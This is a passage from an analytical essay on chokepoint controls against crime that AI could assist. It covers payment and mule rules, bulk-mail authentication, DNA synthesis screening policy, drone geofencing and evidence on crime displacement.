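The numbers may overstate the effect of the complaints. A Latvian bank that served several software sellers ran into a banking crisis in the same month as the complaints. Some sellers also learned to recognise test purchases, so a refused order did not always mean that the seller had no bank. But the sellers' own announcements to their spammers support the researchers' conclusion, and sellers had little reason to make business sound worse than it was.

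The trade in medicines survived; it was bigger and more profitable, and the complaints against it were less thorough. But the sellers' precautions drove customers away. After one programme began asking new customers for photo identification, one of its spammers reported that only about 10 per cent of orders were going through. Some programmes that sold software tried other forms of payment, including Bitcoin, apparently without success. Cryptocurrency may have worked so much better for extortion because a ransomware victim, unlike a shopper, can't go elsewhere when paying is awkward.

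Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found a similar effect on services that flood websites with traffic for a fee. Action against their payment system limited what they could do and made accepting money riskier. Like the spam shops, these services had willing customers who needed an easy way to pay, so the results may apply less well to crimes in which the victim is tricked or threatened into paying.

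### Payments and mail

The spam studies suggest judging a control today by how many suppliers an attacker can choose from and how long it takes to replace one. Controls on payments do fairly well on the second measure. Cisco Talos recommended a delay before payment as one defence against fake payment requests. Since October 2024, Britain's Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations have let a bank hold a transfer for up to 72 hours longer than usual if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, which gives it time to contact the customer.

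A call-back check serves the same purpose inside an organisation. Before paying a new account, an employee phones the person who supposedly made the request, using a number the organisation already has. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to tell customers whether the name they entered matches the account they are about to pay. None of these measures requires anyone to recognise a message written by AI. They inconvenience some honest people, such as a house buyer whose deposit arrives late, so the British rule applies only to suspicious payments.

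Action against money mules is the nearest modern equivalent to closing the spammers' accounts. British rules that took effect in October 2024 require payment companies to refund most people who were tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a financial reason to look for mules among its customers. But mules are spread across many banks, and almost any adult with an account could become one, so a campaign against them can't rely mainly on action by three banks. It can still make mule accounts scarcer and more expensive.

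Limits on bulk mail are meant to stop one sender from reaching millions of people cheaply. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required large senders to prove that their messages come from the address shown and to keep complaints low. Microsoft added a similar proof requirement in May 2025. These are company rules, not laws. They should still work when AI writes every message differently, because they depend on who is sending and how much, not on the wording.

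Talos considers delivery the best point to stop fake payment requests, though the history of spam gives some reason to doubt this. Levchenko and colleagues describe how spammers changed their ways of sending each time defenders closed one, and spam kept arriving even though defenders had focused mostly on delivery. The sellers who advertised through spam found it much harder to replace their banks. But a fake payment request involves no online shop whose bank could be cut off, and a small club can't do much about money mules. For an organisation like that, its mail service and its own payment checks may be the best defences available.

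### DNA orders and drones

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks are meant to keep the material for a biological weapon away from people with no legitimate reason to have it, whatever advice AI may have given them. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, calls synthetic DNA an outstanding chokepoint for governing biotechnology. Its goals for 2030 are that more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, that 90 per cent identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and that buying DNA remains cheap and easy for legitimate customers.

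Screening began as a voluntary practice. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes how it became government policy in the United States, with support from both parties and the industry. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have begun similar efforts. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread screening to other countries without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

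The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) describes a new national policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. The national standards institute, NIST, will test the screening systems instead of relying on suppliers' claims about how well they work.

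The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to supervise purchases. Two bills in Congress also deal with screening, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants them merged into a law that covers every supplier. Major American DNA companies have endorsed rules for the whole market, partly because firms that screen orders now compete with firms that save money by not screening.

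The effect of DNA screening will be much harder to measure than the effect of the payment campaign was. McCoy and colleagues could place an order and see whether it went through, and they had hundreds of accounts to compare. Attempts to order DNA for a weapon are presumably very rare, so a year without one is almost no evidence that screening works. NIST's tests will show whether the systems recognise dangerous orders, but not how many people the checks discouraged.

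While DNA screening has been moving from voluntary practice to official policy, DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, has loosened a control on its drones. Its software used to stop them from taking off in certain areas, such as around airports, without clearance. In January 2025 DJI replaced these limits in the United States with warnings, as it had already done in several European countries. It was free to do so because it had introduced the limits voluntarily, and it argued that pilots are responsible for obeying the law.

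Flying in restricted airspace without permission is still illegal, and American rules require most drones to broadcast their identity and position, which makes a pilot easier to find. The warnings still help careless pilots, who were probably the main people the limits stopped. But the decision shows that an outside control won't necessarily last longer than a safeguard inside an AI model, because both can depend on one company's policy, which the company may change for reasons unrelated to attackers.

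### Do offenders simply go elsewhere?

The usual objection to all these measures is displacement. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) examined 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention that looked for it. They also looked for the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in which a measure reduces crime beyond what it was meant to protect. This can happen because offenders hear about a new measure but don't know how far it extends.

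The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives their results by type. Many evaluations looked for several types, so there are far more checks than evaluations.

| What might change | Number of checks | Displacement | Benefits spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
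| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26 per cent figure is the share of checks in which the reviewers saw evidence consistent with displacement, whether a little or a lot, not the share of prevented crime that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends treating these percentages as a general guide. For thirteen of the evaluations, Guerette and Bowers could estimate how much crime moved to other places. When some crime did move, it was usually less than the measure had prevented.

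The often-quoted overall result, that displacement and diffusion are about equally common, depends heavily on the first row, place. That row accounts for nearly half of the checks and is the only one in which benefits spread more often than crime moved. In the other four rows combined, displacement appeared in 28 per cent of checks and diffusion in 17 per cent. Place matters less to an online fraudster, who can reach a new victim in another country as easily as one next door. The four less encouraging rows are therefore more relevant to much of the crime that AI could help with.

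Researchers can also miss some displacement. The Center points out that offenders may move somewhere the researchers have no data for, or to a crime that is harder to detect, such as internet fraud. Even so, most checks found no displacement, which is strong evidence that it doesn't always cancel out the benefit. Similarly, total deaths fell after Britain's gas supply changed, even though some people switched methods.

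The Center attributes the modest amount of displacement to offenders' motivation, the opportunities nearby and familiarity. Offenders prefer places, targets and methods they already know. A casual shoplifter who finds new security at the local supermarket is unlikely to travel across town to steal, and even less likely to learn burglary. Career criminals and people who offend for money are more willing to make the effort. This fits the spam trade, where most sellers who lost a bank looked for another, and some gave up only when every new account drew the same complaint.

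### Barriers against vehicle attacks

Terrorists may be more determined than most criminals, so vehicle attacks are a harder test. After the 2016 attacks in Nice and Berlin, Western governments did much more to protect pedestrian areas with barriers. Rodde and Olmstead (2025), in *CTC Sentinel*, counted 18 terrorist vehicle attacks in the West between January 2014 and March 2025. Seven were in 2017, the most in any year. The number fell from 2018 and rose again in early 2025.

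The barriers may have contributed to the fall in attacks after 2017, but Rodde and Olmstead connect it with the decline of Islamic State's international threat. They also think that publicity after Nice and Berlin inspired imitators, in which case some fall was likely once the publicity faded. Eighteen attacks in eleven years are too few to separate these explanations from the counts alone.

In *Vehicular Ramming Attacks*, Williams, Corner and Taylor (2022) wrote a crime script from 20 attacks between 2008 and 2019, which they used to assess existing measures and look for other points where someone could intervene. Of four attackers who met obstructions in the street, three went on to use a knife, an example of displacement within an attack. Police shot and killed all four.

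Four cases are too few to give a rate, and the sample leaves out anyone whom the barriers discouraged at the planning stage. The barriers may also have saved lives in the attacks they failed to prevent, since shortening a vehicle's path helps even if the attacker continues the attack. Counting only whether an attack happened would miss that benefit.

### Does AI make switching cheaper?

If unfamiliarity is one of the main reasons offenders don't switch, AI could make switching easier. Someone who knows one kind of fraud could ask a model about another, or have an agent do the unfamiliar part. Two studies provide some indirect evidence for this. The typical account in Anthropic's study of banned hackers used AI for 16 different techniques, and in the other study, AI-written code helped novices get further with tasks they had not done before. Neither study followed people whose usual method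 had stopped working, so neither measured displacement. The evaluations that Guerette and Bowers reviewed all date from before modern AI, so their percentages may be too low for offenders who use it.

AI can speed up switching when attackers need to learn a method, translate a message or research a new type of victim. It should help less when they are waiting for someone else. Spam sellers, for example, waited days or weeks for a new account because a bank was checking them, and knowing more about banking would not have sped up the checks.

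The share of the time that a seller can take payments depends on how quickly banks close the seller's accounts and how quickly the seller replaces them. If the seller uses one account at a time, each account lasts L days, and a replacement takes R days, that share is L ÷ (L + R). With invented figures of 30 days for L and 20 for R, it is 60 per cent. If AI helped the seller find a replacement in five days, the share would rise to 86 per cent. If defenders also used AI and closed accounts after ten days instead of 30, it would fall to 67 per cent.

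The formula leaves out the money that banks hold back, so frequent closures hurt sellers more than the lost time suggests. It also leaves out sellers who keep several accounts open, as some in McCoy's study did. Researchers could test the effect of AI by repeating that study on a present-day fraud. They would record how long blocked offenders take to resume and how many change their method, then compare those who use AI with those who don't.
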